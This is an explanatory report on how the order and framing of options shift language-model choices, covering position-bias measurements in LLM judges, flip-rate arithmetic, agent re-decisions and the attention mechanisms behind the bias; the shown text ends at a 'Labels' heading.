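# Order and Framing Sensitivity as a Source of Reversals in Language-Model Choices

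## What is a reversal, and how could an agent that decides step by step produce one?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text in response to input text, called a prompt. People also use them to choose between options, such as two answers to an exam question, two products, or two ways of writing a program. The choice can depend on things that are irrelevant to the options' merits, including the order in which the options appear and how they are framed. Framing is wording or surrounding text that changes while the options and the relevant facts stay the same. When a model chooses only once, the worst result is a bad choice. An agent, a program that lets a model take many actions in a row, may face the same choice several times and could switch back and forth between the options.

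Suppose a coding agent has to write a program that downloads weather data, and two libraries (packages of ready-made code) would do the job about equally well. At step 4, the agent reads a short description of each, with library A listed first, picks A, and writes some code. At step 11, while planning the next part of the program, it rereads the same descriptions with B listed first, picks B, and rewrites the code. At step 19, it reads them again with A first, switches back to A, and rewrites the code a second time. Neither library has changed, and the agent has learned nothing new about either.

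The example is invented, but the decision is an ordinary one for such agents. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents import a broad range of libraries in the code they submit to real projects. The new libraries they add to a project are mostly for testing and tooling, so a realistic A and B might well be two test frameworks. Models also pick libraries when a prompt doesn't specify one. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) asked them to write code using at least one external library of their own choosing and recorded which they used.

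### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works. The program assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to open a file. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which can take hundreds of rounds.

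Codex's requests are what Bolin calls stateless, meaning that each one contains everything the model has to work from. So when the agent in the example compares the libraries again at step 11, only the text of the prompt connects it to its earlier choice. Normally that text is still there, because the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. The agent might then stick with A through choice-supportive bias, a tendency to keep an answer, and grow more confident in it, because one sees that one gave it. But prompts have a maximum length, so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, which could leave out the choice of A or the reason for it.

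The order of options can also change unintentionally. Bolin mentions an early bug in which Codex listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order. He brings it up because it slowed the system by preventing it from reusing earlier work, and he does not report any effect on which tools the model picked.

How often an agent reopens a question depends on its design. ReAct, a popular method, prompts the model to reason before every action, which Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning When to Plan* as always planning. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct play a Minecraft-like game and search a graph, and varied how many steps it took between plans. Planning at an intermediate frequency worked better than planning at every step or never planning. They attribute this partly to instability, since frequent replanning can lead to backtracking and to oscillation between subgoals, more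 so when the plans are poor. They include this instability only as a concept and don't calculate it during training, using backtracking in the graph task as a proxy. The result makes it plausible that deciding too often does harm, but it doesn't show how much of the harm, if any, comes from the order of options.

Agents in some jobs face similar decisions repeatedly. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) replayed a fixed control program over recorded conversations of an agent running on Anthropic's model Opus. The program's record of the situation was enough to determine nearly all of the agent's turns in telephone-company customer service, but only a small share for an agent working on SymPy, a mathematics library. Coding agents may therefore face fewer strictly repeated decisions than customer-service agents, although the weather program shows how one could arise.

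Here, a re-decision is a later step at which an agent compares the same options again with no new relevant information. Steps 11 and 19 are both re-decisions.

### How a model picks one of two options

The simplest way to get a choice out of a model is a pairwise comparison. A typical prompt, from *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), gives the model an agent's task, a transcript of the agent's progress up to a decision point, and two candidate next steps labeled "Option A" and "Option B". The model must return a single line naming the better step.

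Researchers use the same format to grade the output of other models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge model reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. The paper also describes position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt rather than its content. In one example, GPT-4 compared an answer by GPT-3.5 with one by Vicuna-13B, a small open model. GPT-4 judged GPT-3.5's answer more detailed and superior when it came first, but chose Vicuna's when the researchers swapped the two.

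To produce a verdict, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text at each step, and the surrounding program draws one. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At zero the program takes the most probable continuation, and at higher settings less probable ones come up more often. The log-odds of A over B is the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's, so it is zero when the two are equally probable, positive when A is more probable and negative when B is. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) uses this quantity to estimate how far apart in quality a judge model rates two answers.

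Suppose the model in the library example picks A with probability 0.70 when A comes first and 0.40 when B comes first.

- The log-odds of A are +0.85 in one order and −0.41 in the other. Their average, +0.22, is the **margin**: how strongly the model favours one option once order effects (and, in a fuller test, wording effects) average out. Half the distance between them, 0.63, is the contribution of position. Position outweighs the margin here, so the favoured option changes with the order.
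- The first-shown library gets 70% of the choices in one order and 60% in the other, or 65% overall. Subtracting one half gives a **first-position lean** of 15 percentage points.
- Even with the order fixed, two runs can differ. With A on top, one run gives A and the other B with probability 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.42. This is the **repeat disagreement**, the chance that two runs of exactly the same prompt give different choices.

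The last figure shows why a single switch is not enough to establish an order effect. If the agent picks A at step 4 and B at step 11, the new order may be responsible, or the random draw may have come out differently. Setting the temperature to zero would remove the randomness in this idealised case, but it would not make the agent steadier, because the model would then take the first-shown library every time. The first-position lean would rise from 15 points to the maximum of 50.

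### Four patterns that look alike

An *order flip* is a change in which option the model prefers when the same two options appear in the opposite order. GPT-4's changed verdict on the two chatbot answers is an example. Neither choice has to come before the other. A researcher could send both prompts at the same moment from two computers and find the flip by comparing the replies, and neither copy of the model would have reversed an earlier choice.

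A *three-option cycle* is a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A. Xu and colleagues looked for such cycles in two older judges that compared answers from trios of chatbots. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences failed to form a consistent ranking on about 4% of instructions when the three chatbots differed clearly in strength, and on 8.5% when all three were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was between 21% and 23% throughout. The researchers had already run every comparison in both orders and averaged the results, and they conclude that position bias contributes to cycles but isn't their only cause. That makes sense, because position bias and cycles are logically independent. A judge could give the same verdict in both orders on all three pairs and still have cyclic preferences. Position bias can also reverse a judge's choice between just two options, which are too few to form a cycle.

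Cycles matter in philosophy and economics because someone could exploit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A. He starts with C and a hundred dollars, pays a dollar for each of three trades, and ends with C and 97 dollars. Like the coding agent, he returns to his starting point, but his preferences stay the same throughout. Models may drop such preferences once somebody points them out. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion. GPT-4 produced far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo, and when the researchers asked it whether to keep or remove a cycle, it always chose to remove it.

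In a *return reversal*, an agent chooses A, then B, then A again. This requires only two options, but the same agent must choose between them over time. Each choice may be defensible on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case from the philosopher John Broome in which Abraham sets out to sacrifice his son Isaac, as God has commanded, and turns back at the foot of the mountain. If nobody can weigh obedience to God against Isaac's life, then setting out is permissible and so is turning back. But doing both is worse than never leaving, because by then Abraham has badly damaged his son's trust. An agent that switches back and forth between two nearly equal libraries has a smaller version of the same problem, since either library would have been fine and only the switching is wasteful.

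The record of an agent's work can contain something close to a return reversal. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), a study of coding agents that make unnecessary changes, defines a "reimplementation loop" as a code element that is present at one turn, absent at a later one, and present again after that. The measure is easy to compute, but it counts every instance of this pattern, whatever the cause. It would include an agent that deletes a function and then has good reason to put it back because a test needs it.

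With several agents, shared work can go from A to B and back to A even when each agent keeps the same preference. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) studies agents with separate tasks that took turns on the same code. It counts a "redo" when one agent adds at least three lines, the other removes them, and the lines return on the next turn. Access to the edit history was expected to discourage redos. The transcripts suggested instead that agents often mistook the other agent's edits for a failed attempt at their own task, and that the history made it easier to restore their own earlier version.

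A *justified change of mind* follows new and relevant information. Suppose the coding agent had learned before step 11 that library A had a security hole, and before step 19 that its maintainers had fixed it. The sequence would again be A, B, A, and every choice would be correct. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) recommends building agents that make more such revisions by recording each decision along with what it depends on, routing relevant news to that decision while it can still be revised, and checking when each change takes effect. But a revision prompted by news can still be wrong. In the study's controlled tests, misleading news reduced the number of correct decisions, and the reduction was larger where the model's judgment was weak.

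It can be hard to tell a justified revision from a return reversal. Lucassen and colleagues propose that an agent should abandon part of its plan when regenerating the plan from some earlier point, with all the information now available, would lead to a different immediate priority. This rule works if the plan depends only on the information. It can fail for an order-sensitive model, because regenerating the plan with the libraries listed in reverse order may produce a new priority even though the agent has learned nothing.

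Psychologists have long used a similar term, "preference reversal", for a mismatch between what people choose and how they price the options, which doesn't require anyone to go back to an earlier choice. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, found that people who chose the bet with the better odds often put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. In a recent version by López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024), in *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, one pair of bets offered 8 euros with a probability of 29 in 30, or 24 euros with a probability of 10 in 30. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* defines the term more broadly, applying it to any two equivalent methods or framings that yield opposite preferences. An order flip would arguably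 qualify under that definition, but a return reversal would not, because it requires a sequence.

### From flips to returns

Most of the evidence on order and framing comes from pairs of separate prompts. An order flip becomes a return reversal only if one agent sees one presentation and acts on it, sees the other and acts on that, and then sees something like the first again. In the library example, all of this happened by assumption. Whether it happens to real agents depends on how large the effects are, what changes between steps, how close the options are, and whether the earlier choice is still in the prompt when the agent decides again.

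## How often does swapping two options change a model's verdict?

The swap test is the standard way to measure how often order changes a verdict. A researcher asks a model to compare two options, then asks again in a fresh conversation with the order reversed. In the library example, the second prompt would describe B before A but otherwise use the same words as the first.

The model usually replies with a place in the prompt, such as "Option 1", so the researcher has to translate each reply back into the library that stood there. Without this step the result comes out backwards. A model that replies "Option 1" both times looks consistent, but it has picked A from the first prompt and B from the second. A model that prefers A in either order replies "Option 1" and then "Option 2". If the prompt also allows ties, the two replies can combine as follows:

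| Reply with A first | Reply with B first | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | Option 2 | A wins in both orders |
| Option 2 | Option 1 | B wins in both orders |
| Option 1 | Option 1 | Order flip: the model follows the first slot |
| Option 2 | Option 2 | Order flip: the model follows the second slot |
| Tie | Tie | Stable tie |
| Tie | Option 1 or 2 (or the reverse) | Tie in one order only |

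The researcher repeats this for many pairs and calculates the flip rate by dividing the number of flips by the number of pairs. Researchers differ in how they treat the last row, where the verdict changes but doesn't move from one option to the other. Some count it as a flip, some report it separately, and some drop the pair.

Besides position and chance, the candidates' labels can cause a flip. If the prompt calls the candidates "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", swapping the answers while leaving the labels in place changes each answer's label as well as its position. Zheng and colleagues tested this by renaming the assistants. With the original names, Anthropic's early model Claude-v1 favoured the first answer on 75.0% of pairs. With the new names, it favoured the first answer on 11.2% and the second on 28.7%. Much of its apparent position bias was therefore a preference for the name "Assistant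 A". Renaming made almost no difference to GPT-4.

### The first measurements

Zheng and colleagues designed their test to be hard, and they note that even people sometimes couldn't tell the two answers in a pair apart. They ran GPT-3.5 twice on each opening question of MT-Bench, their set of 80 open-ended conversations, and had three models compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2%, and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored the answer shown first.

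"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" proposed a rule that many later evaluations adopted: an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and an inconsistent pair counts as a tie. The rule makes chatbot rankings fairer, but it also hides reversals, because a reader of the ranking can't tell whether the judge found two answers equal or changed its verdict when they were swapped.

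Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, extended the test to 15 judges and more than 150,000 judgments, and separated three quantities:

- Repetition stability is how often a judge gives its most common answer when it sees an identical prompt several times.
- Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders. A tie in only one order counts as inconsistent.
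- Preference fairness runs from −1, for a judge that always follows the first slot, to +1, for one that always follows the second.

The first measure, repetition stability, is used to rule out chance. GPT-4 scored 0.97 on MT-Bench, over three runs per prompt. If each unstable prompt split two to one, two runs of the same prompt would disagree about 6% of the time. GPT-4's position consistency was 0.82, so swapping the answers changed its verdict on 18% of pairs, three times as often. Across the 15 judges, position consistency on MT-Bench ranged from 0.57 to 0.82. The lowest valid score was on DevBench, a set of software-development tasks, where Claude-3-Haiku was consistent on only 23% of pairs.

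### Results from 2026

Lech Mazur (2026) released a position-bias benchmark on GitHub in April. Each of its 193 pairs consists of two lightly edited versions of the same story, and each model judges every pair in both orders. The first run covered 27 models and produced 10,422 answers, according to *Ingest* (2026), a set of notes on the release. The median model reversed its verdict on about 45% of "decisive" pairs, apparently those where it named a winner both times. The worst, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, did so on 66%. In a later run with 36 models, the median was 41.3%, and models ranged from about 20% to 73%. The lower median may only reflect a different mix of models.

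A judge that ignored the stories and tossed a fair coin each time would flip on half the pairs, and the median model flips only slightly less often. Two lightly edited versions of a story may be equally good, in which case neither verdict is a mistake. But close comparisons like these are the relevant case for the coding agent and its two libraries.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, tested pairs of similar summaries that were not edited copies of each other. Four models each summarised the same 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. Judges favoured the longer summary, which won 74% of the decided pairs, so the researchers had the models revise their summaries until nearly all were about a tenth of the article's length. The four summaries of each article formed six pairs, or 1,200 pairs across all articles.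 Four judges compared every pair in both orders, once with the article above the summaries and once with it below.

When the prompt required a winner, the share of pairs on which a judge flipped ranged from 23.7% for GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to 53.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Chance variation is too small to explain that spread, because no judge's flip rate moved by more than six percentage points when the researchers ran part of the test three times with identical prompts.

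As a possible remedy, Zarei and colleagues let judges answer "Equal" when they couldn't separate the two summaries. The share of pairs on which a judge switched from one summary to the other fell in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. But judges often answered "Equal" in one order and named a winner in the other. When those cases are included, total disagreement between the two orders rose in six of the eight combinations. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, switches fell from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs, while total disagreement rose to 39.2%.

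With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 used the new option on only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its flip rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. The option's presence in the prompt seems to have pushed the model further towards the first summary. The researchers also estimated how far incidental changes in wording could move each result. Of the eight changes in flip rate, only this rise and the two falls for GPT-5-mini exceeded that amount, so the other five are too small to rely on.

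Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report much lower rates. They evaluated 21 judges from nine providers at temperature zero, with built-in reasoning switched off or restricted where the provider allowed it, and measured flip rates for 17 of them. The average flip rate was 9.9% on MT-Bench pairs that human experts had judged. It was 17.3% on JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder items in subjects such as mathematics and coding, each labeled to show which answer is correct. Thirteen of the 17 judges flipped more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. The rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 12.7% to 38.0% for GPT-4o-mini. It fell for two of the strongest judges, from 3.8% to 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 3.5% to 2.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

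A likely reason for this split is that a judge can easily tell the right answer from the wrong one when it can solve the problem, but otherwise both answers look plausible.

### Flips and lean

Some researchers report the first-position lean instead of the flip rate, and the two measures can make the same model look very different. A short calculation shows how they are related.

Let F be the share of pairs on which the model picks the first slot in both orders, and S the share on which it picks the second slot in both. Ignoring ties, the flip rate is F + S.

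To get the lean, count choices instead of pairs. Every pair yields two choices. An F pair gives two choices to the first slot, and an S pair gives none. A consistent pair gives exactly one, because the preferred option stands first in one of the two prompts. The share of all choices that go to the first slot is therefore

F + (1 − F − S)/2 = 1/2 + (F − S)/2

and the lean is (F − S)/2. Anyone who knows both published figures can work backwards: F is half the flip rate plus the lean, and S is half the flip rate minus the lean.

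In Mazur's benchmark, GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting has a flip rate of 66.3% and a lean of +32.3 points. These figures imply that it picks the first slot in both orders about 65% of the time and the second slot in both orders about 1% of the time, so almost all its flips favor the first slot. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B has a flip rate of 51.7% and a lean of only +6.7 points. It picks the first slot in both orders about 33% of the time and the second slot in both orders about 19% of the time, so it flips in both directions.

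Zarei and colleagues counted F and S directly, so their data can be used to check the formula. For DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first, F is 52.25% and S is 1.00%. From these, the formula gives 75.6% as the share of choices that went to the first slot, which matches the figure the researchers report. The table compares some of their results with Mazur's.

| Judge and test | F | S | Flip rate | Lean |
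|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, stories (Mazur) | 65% | 1% | 66.3% | +32.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, stories (Mazur) | 33% | 19% | 51.7% | +6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first (Zarei and colleagues) | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.2% | +25.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, article last (Zarei and colleagues) | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% | −15.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, article first (Zarei and colleagues) | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% | +6.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, article last (Zarei and colleagues) | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | −0.5 |

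A model's flip rate must be at least twice the size of its lean, but it can be much higher. Qwen3.5-122B and GPT-OSS-120b with the article first have the same lean, but Qwen flips twice as often. With the article last, GPT-OSS-120b flips on nearly a quarter of pairs but has almost no lean, because its flips towards the two slots cancel out.

For the coding agent, the flip rate matters more than the lean. If the agent compares the two libraries again in the opposite order, it will switch its pick on either an F pair or an S pair. Knowing the lean helps predict which library it will pick, but is little help in predicting whether it will switch.

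Qwen's numbers also fit a simple model in which the judge ignores the stories and picks the first slot with probability 0.567 every time. Such a judge would pick the first slot in both orders on 0.567² = 32% of pairs and the second slot in both orders on 0.433² = 19%, within about half a point of the actual values. This doesn't prove that Qwen chose at random, since a judge that always gave the same answer to a given pair in a given order could produce the same totals. GPT-5.4 fits the model less well. Random choice with the same slot bias as GPT-5.4 would give a flip rate of 71% instead of 66%, so the content of the stories seems to have had some influence on its choices.

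The preference fairness score of Shi and colleagues measures the same thing as the lean. Their formula multiplies the number of flips towards each slot by that slot's share of all flips, subtracts one product from the other, and rescales the result. In the notation used here, that is (S² − F²)/(S + F), which simplifies to S − F, or minus twice the lean. Claude-3-Haiku scored +0.75 on DevBench with a position consistency of 0.23, so its flip rate was 77%. About 76% of pairs followed the second slot and 1% followed the first, nearly the reverse of GPT-5.4's pattern.

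The direction can also change within a single model, so one test is rarely enough to conclude that a model generally prefers the first option. GPT-4 leaned slightly towards the second slot on MT-Bench and towards the first on DevBench. In the summary test, DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the first summary when the article came first and the second when the article came last. In seven of the eight combinations, the judge favoured whichever summary was next to the article. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that models comparing résumés and colours favoured the first option when all the options were good and later ones when quality was lower.

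Low published figures for position bias need the same care. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (not the paper of the same title by Shi and colleagues) compared five judges and reported position bias of 0.04 or less, far below the effect of formatting. If 0.04 is a lean, meaning a net preference for one position, it is compatible with flip rates as different as 8% and 40%.

Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between one half and the first answer's share of wins, which is the size of the lean. By the formula, the lean can't be more than half the flip rate, but for Qwen 3 8B they report a bias of 0.192 and a flip rate of 18.9%. The two numbers come from separate runs, and MT-Bench permits ties, which could distort the comparison. The numbers would also make sense if the published bias were F − S without the division by two. Until the cause of the mismatch is clear, it is safer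 to use the paper's flip rates and leave its bias figures out of the calculation.

### Why the rates differ so much

The choice of pairs explains a good part of the difference between flip rates of 2% and 66% for leading models of the same few months. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same judging prompt for three matchups. It was consistent on 67.5% of pairs when GPT-3.5 faced Claude-v1, a close rival, and on 98.8% when GPT-3.5 faced the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Consistency also depended on the subject, at 86% on mathematics and coding questions but only 36% on the humanities. The same judge will therefore have a low flip rate on a benchmark of lopsided matches and maths problems and a high one on a benchmark of near-identical stories.

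Three models appear in more than one of the 2026 tests:

| Flip rate | MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) | JudgeBench (Norman and colleagues) | Summaries, no ties allowed (Zarei and colleagues) | Near-identical stories (Mazur) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% | 28.0–45.9% | – |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 5.2% | 11.5% | 23.7–25.2% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | – | 66.3% |

The GPT-5.4 row is the most striking but also the hardest to interpret, because the two studies used different reasoning settings as well as different pairs. Norman and colleagues turned the model's reasoning off, while the 66.3% comes from a high reasoning setting. GPT-OSS-120b gives a better comparison because neither study suppressed its reasoning, and its flip rate still more than doubled between JudgeBench and the summaries.

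Ties and denominators can change the result without any change in the model's behaviour. When GPT-5-mini could answer "Equal" and the article came first, its 1,200 pairs of summaries divided as follows: the same summary won in both orders on 48.2%, the verdict switched from one summary to the other on 12.8%, a tie appeared in one order only on 26.4%, and both orders gave a tie on 12.6%. From these figures a researcher could report any of three flip rates:

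- 12.8%, counting switches as a share of all pairs.
- 21.0%, counting switches as a share of the pairs with a winner in both orders.
- 39.2%, counting every change of verdict as a share of all pairs.

Mazur's term "decisive" pairs suggests the second method, whereas Norman and colleagues use the third, counting any difference between the two verdicts. Their method should give higher numbers where ties are common, so the counting rule does not explain the gap between their results and Mazur's. If anything, a common rule would widen it.

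The flip rate also depends on the prompt's layout. Moving the article from below the summaries to above them raised DeepSeek-V3.1's flip rate from 32.7% to 53.2% but lowered GPT-5-mini's from 48.6% to 27.1%. Results can also differ between tests that use the same questions. Llama 3.3 70B was inconsistent on 20% of MT-Bench pairs in Shi and colleagues' test and on 7.7% in Norman and colleagues' test. Shi and colleagues paired every chatbot's answers with Vicuna-13B's and set the temperature to 1, while Norman and colleagues used the pairs that people had judged and set the temperature to 0. Either difference could explain the gap.

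Flip rates also depend on the model. On the same 350 JudgeBench items, with the same prompt and counting rule, they ranged from 2.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 38.0% for GPT-4o-mini. The judges in the summary test are models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might flip less often on the same pairs. But a low flip rate on JudgeBench is weak evidence that a model will be consistent when the options are nearly equal. GPT-5.4 flipped on about a tenth of the JudgeBench items and on two thirds of the story pairs, and a choice between two nearly equal libraries is more like the story pairs.

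## Which comparisons flip, and why does position matter to a language model?

In the library example, the favoured library changed with the order because position outweighed the margin. The same condition applies to any pair. Let m be the margin and p the contribution of position, both in log-odds. The log-odds of choosing A are m + p when A comes first and m − p when B comes first. The verdict flips when these have opposite signs, which happens exactly when p is larger than m in absolute value. If p were about the same for every pair, only the pairs with the smallest margins would flip.

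### Close pairs flip more

Shi and colleagues looked for this pattern across their 15 judges. They measured the quality gap between two chatbots by how far one chatbot's overall win rate was from one half, counting each tie or flip as half a win. Consistency was lowest when the two chatbots won about equally often and highest when one nearly always won. The lengths of the question, the answers and the whole prompt made little difference.

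The measure produces part of this pattern. If one chatbot wins a share w of the pairs in both orders and loses a share l in both orders, the ties and flips cancel out and the gap is half the difference between w and l. If a judge flips on 60% of pairs, w and l together can't exceed 40%, so the gap can't exceed 0.20. A large gap therefore guarantees high consistency. Small gaps are more informative, because a judge could be perfectly consistent while each chatbot won half the pairs. Consistency did fall at small gaps, although many individual pairings departed from the trend. Pairs on which the 15 judges disagreed were also more prone to position bias.

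A cleaner test controls the difficulty without using the judge's own verdicts. In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) gave five models 7,609 questions in Italian, each with two possible answers, and tested every question with the answers in both orders. In the easiest version, the prompt included a passage containing the correct answer. The middle version kept the same answers but left out the passage. In the hardest, both answers were irrelevant to the question, and the researchers arbitrarily labeled one correct. The table gives each model's accuracy with the correct answer first minus its accuracy with the correct answer second, in percentage points.

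| Model | Passage supplied | Passage removed | Both answers irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.1 | +3.3 | −17.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 | +2.1 | +15.3 | +35.4 |
| Gemini 2 | +1.7 | −6.9 | −26.6 |
| Phi-4-14B | +1.1 | −12.4 | +41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.4 | +37.4 | +54.0 |

Order made a large difference to all five models when nothing settled the question, but almost none to four of them when the passage settled it. Invalid replies make some of the larger figures harder to interpret. With the passage removed, for instance, Llama gave 507 invalid replies in one order and 2,026 in the other. The direction of the effect can also change. Phi-4 favoured the second answer in the middle version and the first answer in the hardest.

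### Predicting a flip from one order

*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) compared flipping pairs with stable ones. Four small open models, three from Alibaba's Qwen3 family plus Llama-3.1-8B, judged 534 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, each containing one correct answer. They flipped on between 31.5% and 50.4% of pairs. Chance did not appear to cause the flips, because no verdict changed when the researchers repeated 100 prompts unchanged, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts.

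With the answers in their original order, the judges agreed with the reference on 60–69% of the stable pairs and 47–51% of the flipping ones. On a flipping pair, a judge picks a different answer in each order, so it is right exactly once and its accuracy over both orders must be 50%. This mostly explains the 47–51% range, which is therefore not good evidence of guessing. Accuracy on stable pairs is more informative because it could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The judges beat chance on these pairs but were still wrong on 31–40% of them.

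The researchers then tried to predict flips from a single order. Inside a model, each token (a word or piece of a word) has a list of numbers called activations, which every layer updates. A linear probe is a simple formula that multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The researchers fitted the weights on pairs whose outcome they knew, then tested the probe on other pairs. They used activations from just before the verdict in the first order, so the probe's input included nothing from the swapped prompt.

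Given a random flipping pair and a random stable pair, the probe assigned the higher score to the flipping pair 62% of the time for Llama and 85% of the time for Qwen3-8B, where guessing would give 50%. A baseline that combined the judge's stated confidence, the log-odds of its verdict, the lengths of the answers and the judge's choice did 6 to 11 points worse for every judge. The probes also worked on MT-Bench without refitting.

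The log-odds alone predicted flips fairly well for Qwen3-8B, at 74%, but barely at all for Llama, at 52%. Log-odds can be a weak predictor even if flips depend on the margin, because log-odds from one order combine the margin with the effect of position. The judges had also written brief reasoning before the measurement, which may have already fixed the verdict.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information associated with flipping. It doesn't show that this information causes the flip, or even that the model uses it. Suppose a judge does badly on chemistry questions and flips its verdict on many of them. A probe that detected chemistry would predict flips, yet erasing the information about chemistry from the activations might leave every verdict unchanged.

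To find causes, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the verdict changes. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) did this with 41 open models by disabling selected attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. Disabling the few heads that mattered most reduced position bias by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for heads chosen at random. Disabling heads selected on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others, by 51%. A small part of the network therefore accounts for much of the bias, though not all.

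### Causal attention

At each layer, an attention head updates a token with a weighted mix of information from other tokens. In nearly all current language models, attention is causal, meaning that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. When library A comes first, the model processes A's description with no information about B, then processes B's description with A's available. Swapping the libraries reverses this, so the model performs a different calculation on the same words.

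*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can favour the beginning of a prompt. Suppose each of three tokens spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token has drawn a third of its information from each of the three. In the second layer it draws on all three again, but the second token now also contains information from the first, so the first token's share rises to 61%. After a third layer it is 79%.

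Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the network's weights, this share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, regardless of the text. They also trained small networks on an artificial lookup task in which the answer was equally likely to be in any position. Networks with more layers had a stronger bias towards early positions.

The proof leaves out the fact that real models add each layer's output to a token's existing activations instead of replacing them. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes this addition and finds that the first token does not necessarily dominate. With a finite number of layers, influence is often U-shaped, strongest at the start and end of the prompt.

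An option could also contribute heavily to the model's final activations and still lose, if what it contributes counts against it. And many judges favour the second slot. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-sensitive verdicts on SummEval, a set of rated news summaries. It favoured the second slot in 794 of them and the first in one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second slot, by 273 to 27, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much closer to even.

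Position bias also does not require causal attention. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, and found position bias in every one. Most favoured the first option over the last. The exception was DeBERTa, an older design whose attention runs in both directions, which had an extreme bias towards the last option.

### Positional encoding

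Models also need information about each token's position to distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". The most common way to add it, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates the vectors used to match each token with others by an angle proportional to the token's position. The strength of a match then depends on the distance between the tokens and tends to fall as that distance grows. Because the model writes its verdict at the end of the prompt, this favours the option shown last.

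Causal attention and positional encoding can therefore have opposing effects. Wu and colleagues calculated the net effect for a simpler encoding, which subtracts a fixed amount d from the match score for each token of distance. In a network with t layers, the token with the greatest combined influence is about t/(eᵈ − 1) tokens back. With d = 0.1, that is 95 tokens back in a 10-layer network and 285 in a 30-layer one. RoPE produces the same trade-off with a gentler decay.

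On this account, the favoured slot might depend on how long the options are, but Shi and colleagues found that length matters little. The account fits the summary test by Zarei and colleagues better. Most judges in that test favoured whichever summary was next to the article, which could happen if nearby text matched more strongly.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that order can affect a model's output only through causal attention and positional encoding, because every other operation treats a token the same way wherever it appears. Their method, PINE, changes both by letting the options attend to each other in both directions and by replacing their prompt order with positions based on how strongly they match each other, calculated without positional information. Wang and colleagues prove that the output is then the same for every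 order. With PINE, models judged pairs of reasoning answers 8 to 10 percentage points more accurately.

*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024) gets the same guarantee by stopping the options from attending to each other and removing information about their order. The resulting input is unlike anything in the model's training data, which can reduce accuracy. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, address this by training the model on prompts in the new format.

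The proofs show how order comes to affect the verdict, but not why one model favors the first position and another the second.

### Labels

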